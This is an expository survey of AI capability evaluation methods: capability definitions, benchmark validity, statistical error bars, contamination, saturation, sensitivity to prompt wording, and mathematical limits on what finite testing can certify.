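# Methods for Characterising What an AI Model Can Do Beyond Fixed Benchmarks

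## Capability, performance and validity: the basic concepts

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model tests what the model can do or how it tends to behave. Most current evaluations concern large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text that produce text in reply to a written input, the prompt. The standard evaluation is the fixed benchmark, a set of questions or assignments that stays the same for every model and comes with a rule for marking the answers. Benchmarks make models comparable, and their scores help people decide which model to buy, release or restrict. But those people usually want to know how the model will do on work that nobody has yet given it, rather than on the benchmark questions themselves. Researchers have tried many kinds of evidence for this, including statistical estimates of ability, scales of task difficulty and measurements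 from inside the model.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 addition questions correctly, and someone reports that it "can do arithmetic". They are generalising from 100 questions on one occasion to millions of other sums, to subtraction and multiplication, which the test left out, and to other wordings and settings. They are also assuming that the model got its right answers by adding, and not by recalling sums from its training text. These inferences are reasonable, and people make similar ones from school exams, but each can fail while the others hold.

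### Items, tasks and families

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) defines these steps formally. An *item* is one test instance, such as a question or a situation in which the model has to use a tool. A *task* is a pair $t = (Q_t, \phi_t)$, where $Q_t$ is a probability distribution over items and $\phi_t$ is a judge, the rule that turns an item and the model's output into a result, such as pass or fail. To run the task, an evaluator draws an item from $Q_t$, collects the output and applies the judge. The results of many repetitions would approximate the model's *response distribution* on that task. If the judge counts errors, the mean of that distribution is the *task risk*, $\mu_t$.

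The *task family* $T$ is the whole set of tasks that a claim is about, whether or not anyone tests them. A *capability* is any quantity that depends only on the model's response distributions over the tasks in $T$, so it summarises how the model behaves across the family. In Wu and colleagues' addition example, each pair of numbers $(a, b)$ is a separate task with a single item, and the judge checks the output against $a + b$. There are infinitely many pairs, so no test can cover the whole family.

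On this definition, a capability claim must specify both a family, such as two-digit sums, and a summary, such as 90% correct with every pair counted equally. "Can do arithmetic" is not yet a capability claim because it specifies neither.

Wu and colleagues mention the *risk profile*, which is the full list of task risks, and the *worst-case risk*, which is the largest of them. Averaging the profile gives a third summary, the *average risk*, which an ordinary benchmark score estimates. The choice of summary matters because two models with the same average risk can have very different worst-case risks. For example, suppose a model adding pairs of two-digit numbers always fails when the second number ends in 7 and is otherwise correct. It fails on 810 of the 8,100 possible sums, so its average risk is 10%, but its worst-case risk is 100%. A model that fails at random on one attempt in ten,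 whatever the sum, has an average risk and a worst-case risk of 10%.

Both models would score about 90 on a random test of 100 questions, but they need different treatment. Asking the erratic model three times and taking the majority answer raises its accuracy to about 97%, if the slips are independent. Repeating the question 20 + 17 does not help the model with the blind spot. A test can also miss a rarer fault. If a model fails only when the second number is 97, its average risk is about 1%, and it will get a perfect score on the roughly one third of random 100-question tests that contain no such sum. Wu and colleagues prove theorems about how far this problem extends. The worst case also depends on how finely tasks are divided. If all two-digit addition counts as a single task, that task's average hides the blind spot.

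Real models show a gap of this kind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When every repeat and every variant in a group had to be right, the same five averaged 85.8%. The prompts were developed from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the figures probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. This selection does not explain the gap between the two scores, because both come from the same prompts.

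### What a score measures

So far, "capability" has meant a description of behaviour, but many researchers use the word for a property of the model that causes the behaviour. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) uses this distinction to separate two styles of testing. *Task-oriented* evaluation (Burden's term is performance-oriented) reports how well a system did on a particular test, such as the share of a set of mazes it solved. *Ability-oriented* evaluation tries to infer an ability that applies to any maze, such as the largest size the system can reliably handle.

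The result of the second style should still hold when the test changes. A score of 80% beats a score of 50% on the same mazes, but both systems may be poor if the mazes were trivial, and both scores will drop if someone adds harder ones. A statement about the maximum maze size a system can solve should stay the same. However, the evaluator needs a theory of what makes a maze hard. If the real obstacle is the number of dead ends and not the size, "maximum size" doesn't describe anything in the system. Burden calls this danger reification, the treatment of an abstract idea as a concrete thing. He concludes that evaluators have to validate hidden abilities, not that they should avoid them, which would rule out most of psychology.

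*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers say it measures. An addition test in the form of long word problems, for example, may measure reading as much as adding. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who argued in 1955 that tests of qualities nobody can observe directly need a special kind of checking. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues found that BERT, an early language model from Google, owed much of its high score on tests of logical inference to crude shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises (described in Harding and Sharadin, *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*). Its performance fell on new examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

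*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the standard checks, which can help reveal a shortcut that no one already suspects. One is whether the test covers the whole ability or just the part that is easy to measure. Others use correlations. Scores should agree with those from tests of related abilities (*convergent* evidence) and should not track scores from tests of unrelated ones (*discriminant* evidence). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the correlational checks to 56 benchmarks and 53 models, but runs into a circularity problem. Few if any benchmarks have been validated this way, so a new benchmark can agree perfectly with an old one that was itself measuring the wrong thing.

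*Predictive validity* is the degree to which a test result predicts performance on other tasks, including real use. Burden thinks evaluators should put it first, because calling a system fit for purpose is already a prediction about it. A test can have predictive validity without construct validity. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man, Kevin, who has memorised which vases in a certain collection are genuine Ming and which are forgeries. A test on those vases does not measure skill at detecting forgeries, but it will perfectly predict his work for an auctioneer who handles only those vases, until a new one arrives. Construct validity therefore matters in practice even to evaluators who only want predictions, because if they are wrong about why a system scores well, they can't tell where their predictions will stop working.

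### Default behaviour, elicitation and trying

A low score can also mislead, because language models are sensitive to conditions that have little to do with the ability being tested, such as the wording of the prompt, the presence of worked examples, or the method for picking each next word from the model's probabilities. *Elicitation* means trying to draw out a model's best performance by changing such conditions, adding tools, or *fine-tuning* the model, which is further training on a smaller amount of data. In *Safety by Measurement*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish what a model can do from its *propensities*, which are what it tends to do by default. They also point out that the right amount of elicitation depends on the question. Someone checking for dangerous abilities wants an upper bound and should use as much elicitation as possible, while someone choosing a model for ordinary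 work should test it with the amount of help it will get in that work.

The gap between ability and tendency can appear even in simple choices. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth $15 on average, compared with $10 for the first and $5 for the last. A model can be able to work that out and still fail the item because it tends to choose safe options or reckless ones. In the paper's experiments on six families of models, estimates of capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone.

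Researchers can also find the cause of a failure by giving the model help. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, compares success on a task when the model gets no help, when it receives correct answers to the steps the task depends on, and when it receives false ones. For example, if a model cannot total the prices on a photographed receipt but succeeds once someone types them in, it can add but has trouble reading the receipt.

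A model that succeeds only with help may already have had the ability, or the help may have created it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or direct adjustment of the model's internal workings can bring out, from absent ones, which need training. This distinction is unclear in practice. Harding and Sharadin count success after a very small amount of fine-tuning as indirect evidence that the original model could already do the task. They suggest that the computation needed might serve as a measure of how hard the ability is to elicit.

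Harding and Sharadin's main proposal is an account of what it means for a model to have a capability. They think most practitioners hold, roughly, that a model can do X if there are some conditions in which it reliably does X. This definition is too broad, because a model told to output 57 whatever the question will correctly answer 23 + 34 without adding anything. They therefore propose that a model can do X if, in some set of conditions, it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". In their sense, a model "tries" to add when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding, which requires no view on whether models have intentions.

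They offer a behavioural test for it. The answer to "what is 23 + 34" should change when 23 is replaced with 24, but not when the question is reworded as "what is the sum of 23 and 34". The evaluator discards every output that fails this test and asks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts this account, and Burden regards his own view of capabilities as broadly the same.

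The conditional account handles refusals well. Developers commonly train models on people's preferences between outputs, which makes the models far less likely to produce hate speech, but unusual prompts can still extract it. On the conditional account, the training changed how often the model tries and left the capability in place. The account runs into a problem if the training works perfectly, so that no prompt gets the model to try. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems natural to say that the training has removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin concede this problem and borrow a repair from the philosophy of action, which is to require that some action that would lead to X is practically available to the model. They suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out.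 This fits the intuition, but it makes capability depend on default behaviour, which the definition was supposed to exclude.

Discarding the non-attempts can also hide failures. Suppose the model with the blind spot answers "100" to every sum whose second number ends in 7. Its answer stays at 100 when the first number changes, so these outputs fail the test for trying, and the evaluator drops them. All the remaining answers are correct, so the model counts as able to add, although its worst-case risk is 100%. Harding and Sharadin warn against strong conclusions when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, but this model tries on nine in ten. Anyone relying on the model needs to see the share of discarded answers alongside the verdict.

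### Evidence from outside and inside the model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers and a procedure for calculating with them. Training sets these numbers, called the *weights*, which then stay the same from one prompt to the next. The *activations* are the intermediate numbers the model computes from the weights and the prompt to produce an output, so they differ with every prompt.

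*Black-box* methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while *white-box* methods also use its weights or activations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reserves "white-box" for full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model, and calls partial views of the internals "grey-box". Grey and Segerie reserve "white-box" for a real understanding of the internals, which they think nobody yet has. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most external evaluations are black-box. This limits elicitation as well as inspection, because an outsider testing a model through its public interface may be measuring the safety filters around it.

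The role of internal evidence depends on how capability is understood. For Wu and colleagues, a capability depends only on the model's responses, so activations can at most help predict its responses to untested items. Harding and Sharadin leave room for a larger role. Two different procedures can give the same answers under every condition an evaluator can set up, and then only examining the model's internals could show which procedure it is using.

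## Accuracy on fixed benchmark suites

The most common black-box evidence about a model is its accuracy on a suite of fixed benchmarks, or the share of items it gets right in each. Developers usually publish these figures when they release a model. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers released between 2022 and 2025.

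### What a score estimates

Suppose a model answers 850 out of 1,000 questions correctly. The score of 85% is a fact about those questions, but most readers will take it as an estimate of something more general. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool that nobody has seen, and the score as an estimate of the model's average over the whole pool. Another sample of 1,000 would have given a slightly different score. The *standard error* is the typical size of this chance variation. For $n$ independent questions marked right or wrong, and a score of $s$, it is

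$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{1000}} \approx 0.011,$$

or about 1.1 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which here means from 82.8% to 87.2%. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

Some of the variation comes from the choice of questions. The rest comes from the model, which may answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. An evaluator can reduce the model's share by asking each question several times and averaging the results. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question four times instead of once then halves the variance (the square of the standard error). More repeats can't reduce it by more than two thirds in total, because the remaining third comes from the choice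 of questions.

The formula is unreliable for small tests, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred items. If a model answers all 30 items on a test correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model with a true accuracy of 90% would get a perfect score about 4% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated. In a reading test with several questions on each passage, a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get more than one of them wrong. Suppose the 1,000 questions consist of five on each of 200 passages, and the model always gets all five right or all five wrong. The test then amounts to 200 independent observations, and the standard error rises to 2.5 points. Real tests usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Miller calculated *clustered* standard errors, which correct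 for how closely the scores within each group move together, from the results of Anthropic's models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Standard error if independent | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM (school maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |

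DROP has more than 9,000 questions, but they are not all independent, so its score is about as precise as a score on 1,000 independent questions. Repeated answers to one question are also related, and *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, warns that counting them as separate observations understates the error.

When two models take the same test, an evaluator can subtract their scores question by question. If both models tend to find the same questions hard, much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. Suppose one model scores 85% and another scores 82% on the same 1,000 independent questions. If the evaluator treats the two scores as unrelated, the 3-point gap has a 95% margin of about 3.3 points and could be chance. If the models' results on each question have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to about 2.3 points, and the gap is statistically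 significant.

All of these calculations apply to new questions from the same source. If the source is a set of school exams, a margin of 2.2 points around 85% can't be used to predict accuracy on harder problems or on the messier ones that come up at work.

### Whether the test measures the ability

Benchmark makers seldom draw their questions at random from a defined pool. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring what Matters* that only 17.1% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed used any random sampling. Many makers chose at least some questions because they were easy to get, which can bias the benchmark. For example, students sit the AIME mathematics exam without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on AIME questions would therefore be a poor guide to how well it handles larger numbers.

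Bean and colleagues examined sampling as part of a wider review of construct validity. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out most of those. From the remainder, 29 expert reviewers chose 445 articles that introduced new or substantially changed benchmarks, and answered a standard set of questions about each.

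About 78% of the articles defined the ability they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, has no agreed meaning. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence that their benchmark measured the intended ability. Only 16.0% compared results using statistical tests or uncertainty estimates, such as the error bars described above. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About a fifth required answers in a particular structured format, so a model could fail by giving a correct answer in the wrong format.

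These counts mostly reflect what benchmark makers wrote, and a benchmark can be valid even if nobody argued for its validity. The counts also depend on judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so small differences between the percentages mean little. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The broad conclusion very likely still holds, because the figures for statistical tests and real-world tasks are so low that it would take many coding errors to change it.

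Whether a benchmark is valid depends on the claim it is used to support. GSM8K's creators offered its school-level word problems as a way to study informal reasoning, but the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they want more justification from anyone who uses it as evidence of general logical reasoning. The claim about logical reasoning covers a much larger task family, and GSM8K includes few of those tasks.

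### Contamination by training data

*Contamination* occurs when a benchmark's questions, or close variants of them, appear in a model's training data. This can happen by accident, because models train on large amounts of internet text and most benchmarks are public. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 200 of 1,000 questions and gets 650 of the other 800 right. It will score 85%, although its accuracy on unfamiliar questions is 81%. The standard error, about 1.1 points, does not account for this bias, and a larger test from the same leaked source will have the same bias.

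The most direct check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which models did significantly worse on new questions modelled on GSM8K than on the originals, and they think contamination is the likely cause. A fall is convincing evidence only if the new questions are no harder than the old ones, which is difficult to guarantee.

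A benchmark can also have faults that push scores in opposite directions. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix problems in real software. According to Akhtar and colleagues, OpenAI reported that many of the tasks that models often failed had checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that success increasingly reflected exposure to the relevant software during training. A score on such a benchmark may be too low or too high, and nobody can tell which without examining individual tasks.

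Even if no questions leak, developers try many techniques and keep the ones that raise their scores on a popular benchmark, so over time their methods come to suit that test. Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, calls the extreme case "benchmaxxing", in which a developer pursues high scores while the model lags in the underlying abilities. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) also identifies selective reporting as a problem. If a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model on 1,000 questions and publishes only the best score, luck alone can raise the published score by up to about 1.7 points on average.

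Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers keep some questions private and add a canary string, a unique piece of text that can be used to check whether a model has trained on the file. Access controls can also help. Epoch AI publishes records of its test runs but makes visitors solve a CAPTCHA first, to keep out programs that collect training text from the web. These measures do not prevent developers from gradually fitting their methods to a test whose style they know.

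### Saturation

A benchmark is *saturated* when the leading models score so close together, near its ceiling, that it no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues looked for signs of this in 60 text benchmarks. For each one, they divided the gap between the first and fifth highest scores on a public leaderboard by the standard error of that gap. Their saturation index is $\exp(-R^2)$, where $R$ is this ratio. The index is 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. It was at least 0.7, which the paper classes as high or very high saturation, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

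The figure of "nearly half" depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. They replaced the number of questions with its square root to keep a few benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions from dominating the results. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth 92% on a test of 1,000 questions, their formula treats the test as if it had about 32 questions and gives an index of 0.79, which counts as high saturation. With the real number of questions, the index would be below 0.001, and the benchmark would appear to separate the models well. When they checked the effect of using the real number, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation classes. Their ranking of benchmarks is therefore more trustworthy than the total of 29. The index also doesn't measure how close scores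 are to the maximum, so five models that tie at 30% would get a high value too.

The study also compared features that people expect to protect a benchmark from saturation. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. Neither open-ended questions nor private test sets made a benchmark less saturated, but the sample contained only four private test sets, too few to show that secrecy is useless. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. Saturation was more common among benchmarks over five years old (54.5%) than among those under two (42.9%), but the trend with age was not statistically significant by itself.

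A saturated benchmark can still be valid, in which case the models have probably mastered the task. But high scores can also hide weaknesses that the test is too small or too narrow to reveal. Saturation is a particular problem when trying to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a test that the model passes cannot support that conclusion. Building a benchmark more carefully can delay saturation. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* estimates that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions written and reviewed by experts, lasted about two years, from the end of 2023 to the winter of 2025. Even after a benchmark saturates, transcripts of how models solve its items can contain useful evidence.

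### Dependence on wording

A benchmark usually asks each question in one wording, while users phrase the same request in many ways. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, studied this difference by building an *accessibility profile* for each model. They had a language model rewrite each question from six existing benchmarks several times, changing its sentence structure or tone. They discarded rewrites that shared more than 80% of their words with the original, and then those that other language models judged to have a different meaning. Human annotators agreed with these judgements about 97% to 98% of the time. The study kept only questions with at least five acceptable wordings.

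A question's *accessibility* is the share of its wordings that a model answers correctly, and a model's profile is the set of these shares across the benchmark. Suppose one model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly in every wording and the other 40 in none, while a second model has a 60% chance of success on any wording of any question. Both have a mean accessibility of 60%. Faghih and colleagues test each question in five random wordings and report two measures. Access@5 is the share of questions the model answers correctly in at least one of the five wordings, and Reliable@5 is the share it answers correctly in all five. The first model scores 60% on both measures, while the second scores 99% on Access@5 and 8% on Reliable@5. Access@5 matters more when a person or program can check the answers and try again, and Reliable@5 matters more when mistakes would go unnoticed.

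Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the models in opposite orders in 53% of the 118 pairs of models whose mean accessibility differed by at most 2 points. Such reversals are unsurprising when means are this close. With two wordings instead of five, the two measures would always add up to twice the mean, so if two models had equal means, a model that led on one measure would trail by the same amount on the other. The size of the reversals is therefore more informative than their number. Both gaps exceeded 2 points in only 11 of the pairs, but some gaps were large. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost identical means, but the older model was 10.0 points better on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points worse on Access@5.

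Models can also give different answers to the same wording, so Faghih and colleagues checked whether this explained their results. On TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Different wordings produced more disagreement in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark tested. A language model wrote the rewrites, which may not match how real users write, so the exact figures could differ in practice.

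The profiles also showed changes that can't be seen in average accuracy. When the researchers switched on the "thinking" mode of six Qwen3 models, which makes them reason at length before answering, accuracy on MMLU fell by an average of 3.0 points. But 25% of the questions became more accessible and 32% became less accessible, and the share that the models answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points.

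Results on individual questions are even less stable than total scores. *Measured or Real* (2026) gave models 2,365 school science questions from the benchmark ARC-Easy under 32 set-ups, which varied the wording, the order of the answer options and the number of worked examples. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of a single set-up in measuring how difficult each question was for a given model was no higher than 0.65 for any model. An evaluator who reads through a model's mistakes to find its weaknesses will therefore see some mistakes that result from the set-up.

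### Consistency on easy questions

Humanity's First Exam, the Google benchmark from the previous section, combines repetition with small changes to the question. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks on which a failure would look absurd. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough. When they had to be right every time, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged about 86%. On average, each model failed at least once in about 19 of the 136 groups of variants.

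The best models could solve the tasks on some attempts, so most of this gap reflects unreliable use of an ability they have. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks have been surprisingly useful despite their many faults. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes his view that they are fundamentally broken but can be repaired. In statistical theory, test questions should be kept secret, because people who repeatedly adjust a model to a known test will end up fitting its quirks. Machine learning researchers instead published their tests online and competed on them for years. Hardt's *The Emerging Science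 of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) acknowledges critics' arguments that this encourages gaming and that results transfer poorly to the real world. Yet a neural network's wide-margin win in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest set off the growth of deep learning, the approach behind today's language models.

One explanation is that benchmarks can rank models correctly even when the scores are wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* separates three things a benchmark might get right: the order of the models, the level of their scores, and the ability it claims to measure. It suggests that defenders of benchmarks usually have the order in mind, while critics attack the level or the ability. If leaked questions raise every model's score by 5 points, the levels are wrong but the order is unchanged. Hardt's *The emerging science of benchmarks* (2024) lists whether rankings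 hold up outside the original test among the topics where research has challenged conventional wisdom.

The accessibility study offers some support for this. Ranking models by accuracy on the original wording gave almost the same order as ranking them by mean accessibility, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.99. But leaks and targeted training do not help every model equally, and a developer that trains hard for a particular test can move its model up the ranking without improving it elsewhere. A benchmark is therefore most useful for telling apart models that differ a lot, and is much weaker evidence when two models are 2 points apart. A score of 85% also does not by itself justify expecting 85% of a user's own requests to succeed.

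Several repairs would take little extra work. Evaluators can compare models question by question using the individual results they already have. Faghih and colleagues tested two wordings of half the questions, which takes as many prompts as testing one wording of all of them. On five of their six benchmarks, this estimated mean accessibility about as precisely as an ordinary test estimates accuracy. Bean and colleagues suggest testing incidental skills, such as following a required format, separately. Keeping a benchmark difficult takes more work because its makers must replace questions regularly, and Akhtar and colleagues want makers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a test.

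A carefully designed benchmark can also help answer questions much broader than its own items. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) lists several, including whether AI can do a whole job, carry out AI research, or have new ideas. Some of these benchmarks rely on comparisons. In MirrorCode, models write large software packages from scratch, and they do nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. This is evidence that their skill extends beyond the kinds of code they saw most often in training, and the comparison would be useful even if the scores were too high or too low.

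Epoch AI also asks why scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. The scores may reflect a general ability, which researchers try to estimate from patterns of right and wrong answers using statistical models such as item response theory. Or developers may work on many subjects at once, in which case a high average would be a poor guide to performance on a subject they had neglected.

Epoch AI also tests whether models can learn from repeated attempts at a task without further training, using EBR-bench, in which a model plays a long strategy board game many times. So far, models have improved little, if at all. If that changes, a pre-release score will no longer be an upper limit on what the model can do after weeks of use.

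## Mathematical limits on what finite testing can show

The error bars in the previous section apply to new questions from the same source. Capability claims often cover many sources, or every possible input, and Wu and colleagues worked out how much testing such claims need. A manageable number of tests is enough for a claim about averages if the sources overlap, but no feasible number can show that a model never fails unless the evaluator also assumes something about the model.

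### Average performance across environments

An *environment* is a probability distribution over questions and their correct answers, such as the questions that one hospital's patients send to a chatbot. Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the model's error rate in each of $m$ environments, so that all $m$ estimates are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$. The obvious approach is to test each environment separately. By the standard-error formula, this requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ questions per environment, or about $m/\varepsilon^2$ in total, multiplied by a logarithmic factor to ensure that all the estimates are accurate simultaneously.

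Wu and colleagues prove that without further structure no method can do much better. Their proof uses $m$ environments, each of which always asks its own single question. The model's error rate on each question is either $\tfrac12+2\varepsilon$ or $\tfrac12-2\varepsilon$, set by a separate coin flip. An estimate accurate to within $\varepsilon$ would distinguish the two rates, but this takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ answers to that question, and answers to other questions carry no information about it. If the evaluator asks $n$ questions, at least one environment gets $n/m$ or fewer on average, so $n$ must grow like $m/\varepsilon^2$. With 50 environments and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 20,000 questions, ignoring constant factors. Estimating only the worst environment's error rate doesn't help, because any of them could be the worst.

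Real environments usually overlap, so *importance weighting* can use one set of test answers to estimate a model's error rate in several of them. Suppose 80% of the questions in a homework app are easy and 20% are hard, while a university tutoring service has the reverse proportions. An evaluator tests the model on 50 questions of each kind, and it gets 2 easy ones and 20 hard ones wrong. Easy questions are 1.6 times as common in the app as in the test set, and hard ones are 0.4 times as common. Counting each easy error as 1.6 errors and each hard error as 0.4 gives $3.2 + 8 = 11.2$ errors per 100 questions, an estimated error rate of 11.2% for the app. Swapping the weights gives 32.8% for the tutoring service.

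In general, the evaluator draws each question $z$ from a *proposal distribution* $q$ and multiplies the result by $p_i(z)/q(z)$, which is how much more common the question is in environment $i$ than in the proposal. The weighted results average out to the true error rate for that environment. The disadvantage is extra noise, because one question with a weight of 100 can dominate an estimate. The chi-squared divergence measures how uneven the weights are:

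$$\chi^2(p_i\,\|\,q)=\sum_z q(z)\left(\frac{p_i(z)}{q(z)}-1\right)^2.$$

The *chi-squared radius* $V$ is the largest of these divergences across the environments, for the proposal that makes this largest value as small as possible. In the homework example the half-and-half proposal is the best one, and $V = 0.36$. The variance of a single weighted result is at most $1+V$, so the average of $n$ results has a variance of at most $(1+V)/n$. Wu and colleagues split the results into blocks, average each block and take the median of the averages, which stops a few large weights from spoiling the estimate. The number of questions needed then grows no faster than

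$$\frac{(1+V)\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

If all the environments are identical, the evaluator can use their common distribution as the proposal. Every weight is then 1, and $V = 0$. If no two environments share a question, the proposal must divide its probability among $m$ separate sets of questions, and at least one set gets $1/m$ or less. The weights for that environment average at least $m$ over its own questions, so its divergence is at least $m-1$. An equal mixture of the environments achieves this value, so $V = m-1$, and the evaluator needs as many test questions as it would to test each environment separately.

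The savings can be large between these extremes. Suppose 1,000 environments each draw evenly from a different half of one common pool of questions. If the proposal draws evenly from the whole pool, every weight is 0 or 2, so $V$ is at most 1 however many environments there are. The bound is then 500 times smaller than it would be for 1,000 environments with nothing in common. Wu and colleagues also prove that the $\log m$ factor is unavoidable for some families of this kind. They prove the same for the dependence on $V$, but only for test designs in which no environment puts far more weight than the proposal on very rare questions. Whether the dependence on $V$ is unavoidable without that condition is an open problem.

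These results hold for any model, however erratic, but they assume that the evaluator knows every environment's distribution. In the homework example, the evaluator only needed to know the proportions of easy and hard questions, provided that each kind is the same in both places. Nobody can calculate the probability of a particular message in live user traffic, so in practice evaluators have to use rough categories. They could skip more tests if a few underlying abilities determined a model's results in every environment, but they would have to assume this about the model.

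### Claims about every input

When people say that a program can add, they usually mean that it can add every pair of numbers, not just most of them. For such rule-like capabilities, Wu and colleagues consider the number of inputs on which the model fails. Without any assumptions about the model, finite testing could never determine this number, because some possible model would give the same answers on the tested inputs and wrong answers on all the others.

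It might seem that a simple model has less room for hidden exceptions. Wu and colleagues examine this idea using Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates that turn $n$ input bits into one output bit. An output of 1 stands for a failure on that input. Suppose an evaluator may make at most $T$ queries and wants to know the number of failures to within $M$. The theorem concerns circuits with up to $s$ gates, where $n$ is large enough and $s$ is at least a certain constant times $n$. If

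$$T\,(2M+1)\le 2^{\,n-2},$$

then no strategy can achieve this for every such circuit with a success probability of 2/3, even if it chooses each query in the light of earlier answers.

The proof compares a circuit that never fails with one that fails on a block of $2M+1$ consecutive inputs at a random position. The condition on $T$ limits the chance that any query lands in the block to about one in four. If no query does, the evaluator sees no failures from either circuit and must give the same estimate for both. The true failure counts are 0 and $2M+1$, so any single estimate is wrong by more than $M$ for at least one of them. The faulty circuit is small because it only has to check whether the input lies between two fixed numbers.

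There are about $1.8\times10^{19}$ ways to choose two 32-bit numbers to add. If a program fails on a block of four million of these pairs in an unknown position, a trillion tests will miss the whole block at least 78% of the time. The evaluator's estimate of average performance would still be excellent, because the program fails on only about 2 in $10^{13}$ pairs. The hidden failures matter if one of them would be catastrophic, or if someone is looking for them.

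An evaluator can avoid the theorem's limit by assuming that any faulty model fails often. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which report whether the number of 1s among certain chosen input bits is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the evaluator knows that the correct rule and the model are both parity functions, the model is either always right or wrong on half of all inputs. Twenty random tests would then miss a faulty model less than one time in a million. The theorem also covers only black-box testing, and someone who could read the circuit might spot the two comparisons that define the block.

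### What a run without failures shows

Without an assumption of this kind, a run of successes can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that 300 independent trials all succeed is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099,$$

so the 95% upper bound is just under 1%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, which makes the bound for $n$ clean trials about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Unlike the ordinary standard error, it still works when there are no failures. The bound means that if the failure rate were 1% or higher, a clean run of 300 would happen less than 5% of the time.

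Like error bars, the bound is valid only if the trials are independent and come from the same source as the cases of interest. If the 300 trials are 30 prompts in ten wordings each, and the model handles all ten wordings of a prompt alike, the bound rises to about 9.5%.

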